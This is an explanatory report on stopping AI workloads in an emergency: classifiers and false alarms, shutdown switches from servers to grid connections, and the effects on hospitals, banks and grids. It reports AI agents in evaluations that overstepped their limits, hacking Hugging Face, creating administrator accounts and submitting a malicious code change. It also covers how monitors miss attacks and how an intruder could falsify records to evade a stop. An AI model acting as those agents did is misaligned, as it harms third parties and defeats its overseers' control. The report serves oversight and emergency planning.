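Workload classifiers combine several of these signals. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from work by Heim and colleagues, which Ansari cites. The classifiers used data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains monitoring records from a research computing cluster, and identified AI training across ten model architectures. They relied on power use and network traffic across the cluster, and on core use and memory traffic in individual machines. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run over several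 providers.

### Why a 95% classifier would raise so many false alarms

Suppose an operator has 10,000 jobs running, of which 10 are suspect. Assume that a classifier has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of suspect jobs, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.5 of the 10 suspect jobs. It will also flag 5% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 500. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

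9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9%.

About one in 54 flagged jobs would be suspect. Suspect jobs are so rare that even if the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of harmless jobs, those flags far outnumber the correct ones. The table compares this search with three possible improvements.

| Search | Suspect jobs flagged, on average | Harmless jobs flagged, on average | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
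| All 10,000 jobs, one classifier | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| All 10,000 jobs, two independent classifiers that must agree | 9.0 | 25.0 | 27% |
| All 10,000 jobs, one classifier with 99.9% specificity | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| One customer's 50 jobs, of which 1 is suspect | 0.95 | 2.45 | 28% |

The two-classifier result assumes that the classifiers' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if both use power and network traffic data. Evidence that narrows the search to one customer, such as a reliable IP address, improves the odds about as much as a second classifier and leaves only three or four jobs to examine.

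An operator in a hurry might stop every job that the single classifier flagged. That would interrupt about 500 harmless jobs, compared with 9,990 if the operator halted the whole fleet. But the operator could not be confident of having stopped the threat. If the classifier's misses were independent, there would be only a 60% chance that it had flagged all 10 suspect jobs (0.95^10). The classifier would be more likely to miss a disguised job.

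The example also overstates what existing classifiers can do, because they detect training rather than dangerous activity. Even a perfect one would flag a university's harmless training run but not a rogue agent, because an agent runs on inference. No one has shown that power and network measurements can distinguish an agent attacking a hospital from one writing software.

Monitoring what a model writes and does should provide better evidence, but a company that only rents out the machines may have no right to see this activity. Developers can monitor models they run themselves, but they still miss a lot. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 ten times against 40 simulated attacks. It detected eight of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. The testers designed the attacks specially, so the results don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring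 would catch, but they suggest that a developer should not assume an unflagged job is safe.

### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about an internal cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

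The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence; neither company's records had been enough alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The tracing took about a day from the 19 July alert.

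OpenAI then stopped progressively more:

| Date in July | What OpenAI stopped or cut off |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | Active ExploitGym runs, then the evaluation as a whole; six containers (isolated software environments) and 22 administrator accounts that the models had created; at first, outgoing network access for every workload in the affected research environment |
| By 23 | All known workloads using the same family of internal models |
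| 25 | All training and inference related to the main model involved, and to models derived from it |
| 29 | One more saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic |

Nothing in this list required OpenAI to switch off the accelerators themselves, but the network restriction affected every workload in that environment, although the alert had concerned only one evaluation. The later entries show that it can also be hard to withdraw a model completely. OpenAI owned both the models and the software that ran them, and believed it had shut down the whole family by 23 July, but it found another version running six days later.

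This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. The company asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which was before the tracing began.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded faster when an agent in one of its own evaluations misbehaved. On the morning of 28 July, AISI received an alert about data leaving a testing system, and its evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team found that the agent had submitted a malicious change to a public software project during a single run. AISI stopped all related evaluations, not just that run. Its task was easier than OpenAI's because the alert pointed directly to its own testing system, so it did not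 need a victim's records to identify the source.

Raj reported that OpenAI can now cut off a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to, but in July most of the delay came before the decision. To shorten that delay, OpenAI has since required responders to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement knowing what the agents had done.

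The rule makes the false-alarm rate more important, because an alert that nobody has time to check leads to a stop. If the classifier in the earlier example raised all 509 flags at once and each took ten minutes to check, the operator would need 170 reviewers to clear them within half an hour. OpenAI applies its rule only to the most severe alerts, which should keep the number of urgent reviews manageable.

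### When operators cannot trust their own controls

A narrow stop relies on the control plane's records of which job is running where, and on its reports that a job has stopped. An intruder with administrator rights can falsify both. The intruder might also run a job under another customer's name, or create new accounts as fast as responders remove old ones. Responders may then cancel the job they can see while another copy continues elsewhere.

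Operators can regain certainty by acting on something the intruder does not control, but they usually stop other work as well. The software that runs virtual machines can stop a machine whatever the scheduler's records show, but everything inside it stops too. Disconnecting a rack from the network affects every customer with work in it. In the earlier example, an operator that no longer trusted its records for the first cluster might have to idle 18,100 uninvolved chips instead of none.

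OpenAI faced a similar problem in July. It stopped the evaluation, erased and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, including its Kubernetes environment, database and storage. Such a rebuild would normally interrupt harmless jobs too, but it removes hidden access that responders might miss if they deleted only the accounts they had found.

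Operators can prepare for this by separating risky work. Turner reports that the NCSC's advice describes several levels of isolation for an agent, from sharing a machine with other work to having dedicated hardware. If an agent has a server to itself, responders can disconnect that server without stopping anyone else's work, even if they no longer trust the scheduler. The drawback is that other customers cannot use the hardware when the agent is idle.

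Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC, in interim advice dated 20 August, recommends running agents on separate machines from those that serve the models. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and it warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough. Responders may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. If the agent and model are on separate machines, responders can cut that connection while the accelerators keep serving everyone else. The NCSC also advises using several layers of controls, because agents may find weaknesses in them. It intends to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

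### NVIDIA's Sentry

NVIDIA now sells hardware that can make this kind of cut from outside the computer running the agent. NVIDIA (2026) announced the system, Sentry, on 28 September as an independent watchdog for AI agents. Sentry is software that runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, the agent runs on an ordinary processor, and all its messages to the model must pass through the BlueField-4.

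In a fuller description published on 21 October, NVIDIA (2026) explains that Sentry checks each of the agent's requests against the operator's rules. It also inspects the memory of the environment the agent runs in, so it need not rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or isolate the agent. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds and remains trustworthy even when the agent's host computer can no longer be trusted.

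Sentry does not conflict with NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches in its chips. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, from the German technology site Hardwareluxx, points out that the security functions are on the separate processor, not in the GPU. Sentry can therefore cut off one agent while the GPUs keep serving other customers. For the same reason, it could not stop a model already running on GPUs it did not guard.

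The claimed response time of milliseconds covers only how quickly Sentry can act after it detects a violation. Hardwareluxx says it is still an open question whether the system can reliably detect everything it should, since that depends on the operator's rules and on how well the monitoring software recognises harmful behaviour. An agent that did damage using only permitted tools and connections might not break any rule. The separation would also be less useful if an intruder could change the rules with stolen administrator credentials.

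Sentry will not help with most existing hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes it as part of a reference design, a model companies can use for their own systems, and notes that it requires supported hardware. An operator without that hardware would have to cut off an agent using ordinary software and network equipment, or disconnect the machines running it.

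## Cutting power to servers, halls and sites

Cutting power stops any accelerator, old or new, even if the scheduler's records are wrong. But the same circuits supply other equipment, and cutting power further from the chip stops more of it.

| Switch | What loses power along with the accelerators |
|---|---|
| Remote power control of a server | The server's ordinary processors, memory, local drives and network cards |
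| Rack supply | Every server in the rack, its network switches, and any storage or cooling pumps installed there |
| Hall breakers | All racks on those circuits, often with shared storage and network equipment, and sometimes the cooling |
| Emergency power-off | All computing equipment in the room and usually its cooling |
| Grid connection | Everything on the site that has no backup supply, and the rest when the backup runs out |

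### From one server to a whole hall

Most data-centre servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the rest of the server is off. Operators reach it over its own network and can use it to shut the server down in an orderly way or cut its power at once. In the earlier example, an operator who knew which 250 servers held the 2,000 suspect chips could switch those servers off with a single script. But an intruder who had stolen the right credentials could switch them back on, and staff would then have to cut the power further upstream.

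Racks usually draw power from two separate circuits so that the servers keep running if one fails, and halting a rack requires cutting both. Some of NVIDIA's systems put 72 accelerators in one rack, together with the switches that connect them. If 2,000 suspect chips were packed into as few of these racks as possible, cutting power to all 28 racks would idle only 16 uninvolved chips. If the scheduler had spread the work over 40 racks, cutting power to all of them would idle 880 uninvolved chips.

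A hall is a room full of racks, and its breakers are the switches that disconnect each circuit. Many halls have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over when the outside supply falters. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that large centralised UPS units typically supply 2 to 5 megawatts each. An H100 draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one unit might power 1,300 to 3,300 H100s, or fewer newer chips, which draw more.

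Counting only the idled chips understates the damage from cutting power at this level. A hall may contain storage for customers whose processors are in another hall, and their work would stop too. Cooling often has its own circuits, and staff would normally leave the pumps running when they cut the servers' power, because the chips would soon overheat and slow down or switch off if cooling failed first.

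An emergency power-off is a button or similar control, usually near an exit, that disconnects a room's computers from both the outside supply and their backup batteries. It is meant to protect firefighters and anyone touching live equipment. Not every data centre has one. It works quickly, and whoever uses it doesn't need to know which jobs are running where, but programs get no time to save their work.

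### Why a site can keep running without the grid

A utility can disconnect a site at the substation that feeds it. This is the only switch in the table that someone outside the building would normally control, but it may not stop the computing if the site has backup power. NERC describes three kinds of backup. Some sites have large battery banks, and others have small batteries of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. Both last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or start a generator. The third kind uses a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. The engines can then run as long as they have fuel.

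On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power. A lightning arrester had failed on a transmission line, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Some of the data centres had controls that counted these dips and typically switched to backup after three within a minute. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Sites with these controls remain on backup until staff reconnect them by hand.

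The data centres' own equipment had transferred this load off the grid so that the computers could keep working; the utility had not disconnected any of it. An authority that cut a site's grid connection would probably trigger the same transfer. To stop the chips, it would also have to prevent the generators from starting, or persuade someone inside to cut the supply to the servers. Some new sites have power plants beside them and might barely depend on the grid.

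### Particular chips or a whole data centre

Unplugging a whole data centre requires much less information than unplugging particular chips, but if the building also houses ordinary servers, it stops databases, websites and email unrelated to AI. Operators could reduce this harm by putting accelerators in separate halls with their own circuits, storage and networking. A hospital's AI model and a rogue agent could still be running in the same hall, however, and cutting its power would stop both. Separate halls could also slow down programs that pass a lot of data between accelerators and ordinary servers.

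Barnett and colleagues list a more ambitious measure, consolidating AI hardware in a few registered data centres so that authorities can track and control it more easily. Cutting power to one of these sites would interrupt ordinary computing less, but would remove more demand from the grid at once.

Cutting power to one site may not stop a training run that is spread across many. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. They think a developer might evade a ban on large training runs by dividing a run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Cutting power to one of 20 such sites would stop 5% of the chips, and the run might continue on the rest. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres,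 which may be hard to detect. An emergency responder would need the results of that tracking beforehand to know which sites to disconnect.

Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid as a last resort against an AI system that has spread to personal computers. A shutdown would affect everyone in the area, including people with no connection to AI.

### How a sudden stop affects the grid

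A large halt could also harm people who use no computing from the halted site, by disturbing their electricity supply. This harm depends mainly on how much demand disappears and how quickly, rather than on how the halt is carried out. A software command that stopped every job at a large site would leave the servers idling but still remove much of their demand within seconds. In its 2024 report on training Llama 3, Meta described swings of tens of megawatts as whole jobs started or shut down.

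Power stations have to match their output to demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly falls, their turbines are still driving the generators with the old amount of power. The surplus speeds up the generators, and the frequency of the grid, which in North America should be 60 hertz, rises with their speed. In the first instant, before power stations respond,

rise in frequency per second ≈ 60 × P / (2 × E),

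where P is the lost demand in megawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. On a grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 1,500 megawatts would initially raise the frequency by about 0.23 hertz per second. On a grid with five times as much, the rise would be about 0.05. The same halt is therefore more dangerous on a small grid.

Voltage rises because lines carrying less power lose less voltage. Operators also connect devices called capacitor banks to support the voltage when demand is heavy, and these push it too high once the demand has gone. According to POWER Magazine, generators already at their minimum output also cannot reduce it any further. High voltage or frequency can damage equipment or cause other machines to disconnect.

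In the 2024 event, frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators removed capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, the failure of one line led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of demand. The resulting high voltage caused others to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two disconnections combined. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

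The second wave shows that when some data centres drop off the grid, they can cause others to do the same. A halt at one site might therefore make neighbouring sites switch to backup power, even though nobody had ordered them to stop.

The table compares these events with the demand that some possible halts would remove, assuming each site was running at full power and its demand fell to zero.

| Sudden loss of demand | Approximate size |
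|---|---|
| The earlier example's fleet of 100,000 accelerators, at 1.5 kilowatts each | 150 MW |
| One gigawatt-scale AI site | 1,000 MW |
| Northern Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW |
| A data-centre campus approved in Utah in May 2026 | 9,000 MW |
| All the large computing sites that PJM now serves | 10,000 MW |

Halting a single gigawatt site would remove two-thirds as much demand as the 2024 event, which the grid absorbed without serious trouble. The Utah campus's planned demand, reported in SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, is more than twice what the whole state typically uses, though much of the effect of a halt would depend on how the developers connect it to the grid. The PJM figure (PJM, 2026) includes cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, so halting accelerators alone would remove less.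 All the sites in that figure together make up about a tenth of the demand PJM was serving just before the July event.

### New rules for large computing sites

NERC found that grid operators were poorly prepared for such losses. Their models could not predict how 77% of the operating data-centre load it assessed would behave during a disturbance, SAN reports. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that some losses and power swings happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

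The alert recommends seven voluntary measures, some of which would help with an emergency halt. It advises planners to study what happens if many computing sites drop their demand together, including when the customers themselves cause the drop, and to find out whether each site does AI training, inference or something else. It also advises operators to set up direct communication with the sites, which would let an authority warn the operators before a halt.

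The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, ordered NERC on 16 July to file mandatory reliability standards by the end of 2026. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that data centres could change their demand "almost instantly", as quoted in POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The draft standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). In November NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

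PJM wants large computing sites to stay connected during brief changes in voltage or frequency (known as "ride-through"). Its rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. During a halt, the rules might make a second wave of disconnections less likely, but they would not reduce the initial drop in demand, because the halted computers would stop using power anyway. PJM's planned limits on how fast a site may change its demand would be more relevant. At 100 megawatts a minute, for example, a gigawatt site would take ten minutes to shut down. This would protect the grid but let a rogue agent keep running on some of the chips for up to ten minutes, unless the operator knew which ones to stop first.

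Restarting also needs care, because several large sites reconnecting together could create a sudden demand that power stations were not ready to meet. NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance how quickly sites may return.

### Disconnecting large sites in Texas

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, which provides for cutting off data centres to protect the grid rather than to stop AI. It covers emergencies in which utilities must disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power in a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running.

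The mandatory scheme applies to sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 31 December 2025 to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), the local utility must have a procedure for reducing the site's demand, and any equipment this requires must be in place before the site connects. Such a remote switch would also help an authority trying to halt AI, but the scheme doesn't cover sites that connected earlier.

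The law firm Bracewell (2025) lists two exemptions, for "critical load industrial customers" and "critical natural gas facilities". Both depend on the type of customer rather than on what its computers are doing. Texas rules define the first group as industrial customers for whom losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on their own premises, so a data centre running software for a distant hospital would not obviously qualify.

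So far the law has mainly produced rules, and there appears to be no public record of a utility using it to disconnect a data centre. In October 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) reported that ERCOT would recommend conditions for large customers that share a site with an existing power plant, which would have to reduce their demand before other customers with guaranteed service. The commission has since adopted a procedure for such arrangements, published by the Texas Secretary of State, which gives ERCOT 120 days to study each one and the commission another 60 days to decide. In a separate 5–0 vote, the commission required large computing sites to stay connected during temporary grid disturbances. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that sites that fail to do so may have to disconnect, and that technology companies expect the rules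 to cost them billions of dollars.

The law's purpose also limits its value as a precedent for halting AI. Under a proposed rule described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, customers would disclose any backup generation able to meet at least half their demand. In an emergency, ERCOT could tell them to run it or to use less power. A data centre that switched to its generators could keep computing and still relieve the grid as much as one that stopped. An order to halt AI would have to cover the backup supply as well.

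Other regions may not be able to copy the Texas approach. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

### What the halted work loses

If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour and the power fails at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average. If the failure interrupts a save, the run may have to restart from the previous checkpoint. An orderly shutdown can avoid most of this loss, because the software has time to save first.

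If the 18,100 uninvolved chips in the first cluster of the earlier example were all training with hourly checkpoints, a power cut would erase about 9,050 chip-hours of completed work. A four-hour halt would add 72,400 chip-hours of idle time, and restarting would add more. For a halt of more than an hour or so, its length therefore matters more than the work lost at the start.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 shows how quickly a training run can recover from ordinary faults. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every 2.8 hours. More than 90% of the time still went to useful training, which implies an average loss of less than 17 minutes per interruption. But the system was built to restart automatically, and most of the faults were in individual parts, with the rest of the cluster still powered. After a cut to a whole hall, staff would have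 to restore cooling, networking and storage before any job could resume, and some equipment might fail when it came back on.

A live service has no equivalent of a checkpoint for most requests, and an AI agent may lose track of a half-finished task. The provider can send new requests to another site if it has spare capacity there. Otherwise users have to wait for the servers to restart and reload the model's weights from storage into the accelerators' memory.

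That last step can take longer after a broad halt than after a narrow one. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte and a server can read ten gigabytes per second. A server restarting by itself would load the model in 100 seconds. If 1,000 servers restarted together and all read from storage that could deliver only one terabyte per second in total, each would need about 17 minutes. Operators can shorten this by keeping copies of the weights on each server's own drives, or by restarting the most urgent services first.

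## What hospitals, banks, researchers and cloud customers run on accelerators

In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposed remote off-switches in GPUs, partly because GPUs are so widely used. It listed their use in CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers, television broadcasting, casino machines and game consoles.

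Most of these would keep working if every AI data centre shut down. A CT scanner, for example, turns its X-ray measurements into pictures on a computer in or beside the machine. A halt would stop the scanner's GPU only if it used a switch built into that chip.

| Where the GPU is | Halt of AI data centres | Off-switch in data-centre accelerators only | Off-switch in every GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a scanner, car or game console | Keeps running | Usually keeps running | Can be stopped |
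| In a server with data-centre accelerators that a hospital or bank owns | Keeps running | Can be stopped | Can be stopped |
| In a cloud or AI company's data centre | Stops | Can be stopped | Can be stopped |

NVIDIA's list is therefore a good argument against putting a switch in every GPU, but a weaker one against Petrie's off-switch, which is meant for AI chips such as the H100. Supercomputers are the main exception, because many contain the same accelerators as AI data centres. A hospital that bought its own AI server to avoid relying on a cloud company would also be exposed, because its chips would need licences too.

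NVIDIA also argues that a kill switch would give attackers a single point to exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The signing keys in Petrie's design would be a similar target.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, because foreign customers might not buy a chip that the American government could disable. Days before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The list may still be accurate, but it shows only where GPUs are used. Judging the harm from a halt also requires knowing what would stop working, how soon anyone would suffer and what people could do instead.

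### How much capacity serves customers

A developer can stop research and training without immediately interrupting anyone outside the company. The research organisation Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimates of how much computing this involves. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, so one newer chip may count as several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for five leading developers in December 2025:

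| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI splits the total between research and serving only for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development, including training, and half to serve its products. Research took a larger share in 2024. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving and $1 billion on research, though the research sum was spread over several years. Serving therefore made up 31% to 38% of 2024 spending, depending on how much of the research sum belonged to that year. Epoch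 AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses 40%.

If OpenAI had stopped all its research and training at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents would have gone idle, and its roughly one billion users would still have had a service. If the other four developers divided their compute the same way, the five together could have stopped about 3.1 million H100-equivalents without directly interrupting their customers, but their actual shares could be quite different.

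Developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as experiments at various scales, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. An order that stopped only the final training runs would therefore leave most research computing running. Stopping all research computing would have covered the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion without interrupting ChatGPT, but it would not stop a rogue agent that a customer was running on the public service.

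Stopping research could also harm customers later. Developers use the same computing to test safeguards and to investigate faults in their models, so they might need to keep some of it running during an emergency.

### The rest of the world's accelerators

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The five developers' combined median of 6.1 million would be 38% of the 16 million or 51% of the 12 million. The 3.1 million H100-equivalents that might do research and training would be about a fifth of the 16 million.

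Epoch AI does not break down the remainder, so it gives no share for hospitals, banks or universities. It lists likely uses, including smaller language-model companies, models whose weights anyone can download, video generation, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are another large use. Outside analysts thought Meta's compute in mid-2025 was split about equally between these systems and advanced AI.

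If Meta's recommender systems stopped, Instagram could show posts in chronological order or use a simpler ranking that runs on ordinary processors. Meta and its advertisers would lose money quickly, but few people would be in danger.

A halt could also affect a company other than its target. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Shutting down that building to stop an xAI model would instead interrupt Anthropic's work.

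### Hospitals

American hospitals widely use AI, but the available surveys provide little evidence about whether they could manage without it. The US health department's technology-policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The figure was 86% for hospitals belonging to a larger system and 37% for independent ones. Predictive AI estimates, for example, which inpatients are likely to deteriorate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* notes that such predictions were the most common use, while use for billing and scheduling was growing quickly.

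Many of these predictions may not need accelerators. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the supplier of their electronic health records. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one such model, which Epic, a large American supplier, had designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An accelerator halt would not have stopped this model, because it was a logistic regression, a formula that combines a patient's measurements into a risk score and that any ordinary computer can evaluate almost instantly.

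The same study suggests that clinicians could have coped without the model. Among 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, leaving staff to find them by the usual means, such as examinations and blood tests. Epic later revised the model, so these results may not apply to the current version.

Image triage is a more urgent use. After a suspected stroke, some hospitals send brain scans to software that looks for a blocked artery and alerts specialists on their phones. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) introduced such software at four stroke centres in the Houston area at randomly chosen times. With it, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner after patients arrived. The software processed the scans in the cloud, so halting the accelerators behind it could remove the alert for the next patient. The scanner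 would still work, and a radiologist could examine the images and telephone the specialist, but treatment might start about 11 minutes later, which can matter in a stroke.

In cancer screening, a delay of a few hours would matter less, but a long halt could overwhelm the staff. Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists in a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. If a clinic kept only as many radiologists as it needed with AI and the software then stopped, they would have to do about 79% more readings (1 / 0.56, less the original 1) to return to two per mammogram. Patients would wait longer unless the clinic could bring back staff. Clinics can still return to two readings now, but they could lose that ability as they reorganise around the software.

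Note-taking is less critical. An "AI scribe" records a consultation and usually sends the audio to a supplier's servers, where AI models transcribe it and draft the doctor's notes. Tierney and colleagues (2025) estimated that such tools saved doctors at The Permanente Medical Group in California 15,791 hours over about 2.58 million consultations, an average of 22 seconds each, although some doctors presumably saved much more. If the service stopped, doctors could type their own notes that day, but they would work longer hours or see fewer patients.

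Generative AI, which produces text or images, was still spreading through American hospitals in 2024. A JAMA Network Open study of 2,174 hospitals classed 31.5% as early adopters that year and another 43.7% as delayed adopters, according to TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI*. The study counted generative AI built into the hospitals' electronic records.

Losing patient records would be much worse than losing any of these tools, because doctors might be unable to check allergies or test results. Cutting power to a whole site could cause this if ordinary servers there held the records.

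### Banks and other financial firms

Banks have used AI for years, but they appear to have given generative AI few essential jobs so far. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found "apparently limited use for critical functions". The FSB calls an AI service critical if losing it could seriously threaten a firm's survival, its essential operations or its ability to meet important legal duties.

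British figures also show a gap between using AI and depending on it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI and that outside companies supplied a third of all applications. But the firms rated only about 16% of the externally supplied applications as highly material, according to the FSB. For applications built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, the share was 12%. These are the firms' own ratings, and use has probably grown since. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* promised another survey in 2026.

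Fraud detection is probably the most urgent of the common uses. A bank or card network may have less than a second to decide whether a payment looks suspicious. Many use models small enough to run on ordinary processors in their own computers, and an accelerator halt wouldn't affect those. A bank whose model needed accelerators could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking large foreign payments, but within minutes it might be approving more fraudulent payments or refusing more legitimate ones.

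Fast trading firms usually run their programs on their own machines near the stock exchange, so a halt of cloud accelerators would not stop them. Other investors use chatbots for research. A working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, cited by the FSB, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors behaved differently during the outages, but it does not show that markets failed to function. Investors without a chatbot can still read company reports or postpone a trade.

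Banks' customer-service chatbots often rely on an AI company's models. If a chatbot stopped, customers would have to phone the bank or use its ordinary website, and queues could grow within hours. Banks that had kept enough staff would manage better than those that had replaced most of them.

### Reliance on the same few suppliers

A fallback that works for one bank may fail when many banks need it at once. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of firms. In the British survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

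The Cambridge figures also show that at least 33% of firms must use both OpenAI and Google, since 76% and 57% add up to 133%. However, a firm might use one for customer service and the other for programming, and it would need time to set up either one to do both jobs.

It is unclear how long firms would need to switch between AI services. The FSB suggests that authorities estimate this time and the cost of switching, but it found little evidence that they were examining this in depth. It also found that firms struggled to trace suppliers further up the supply chain. Two AI services from different companies might rent accelerators from the same cloud, so switching between them would not help if that cloud were halted.

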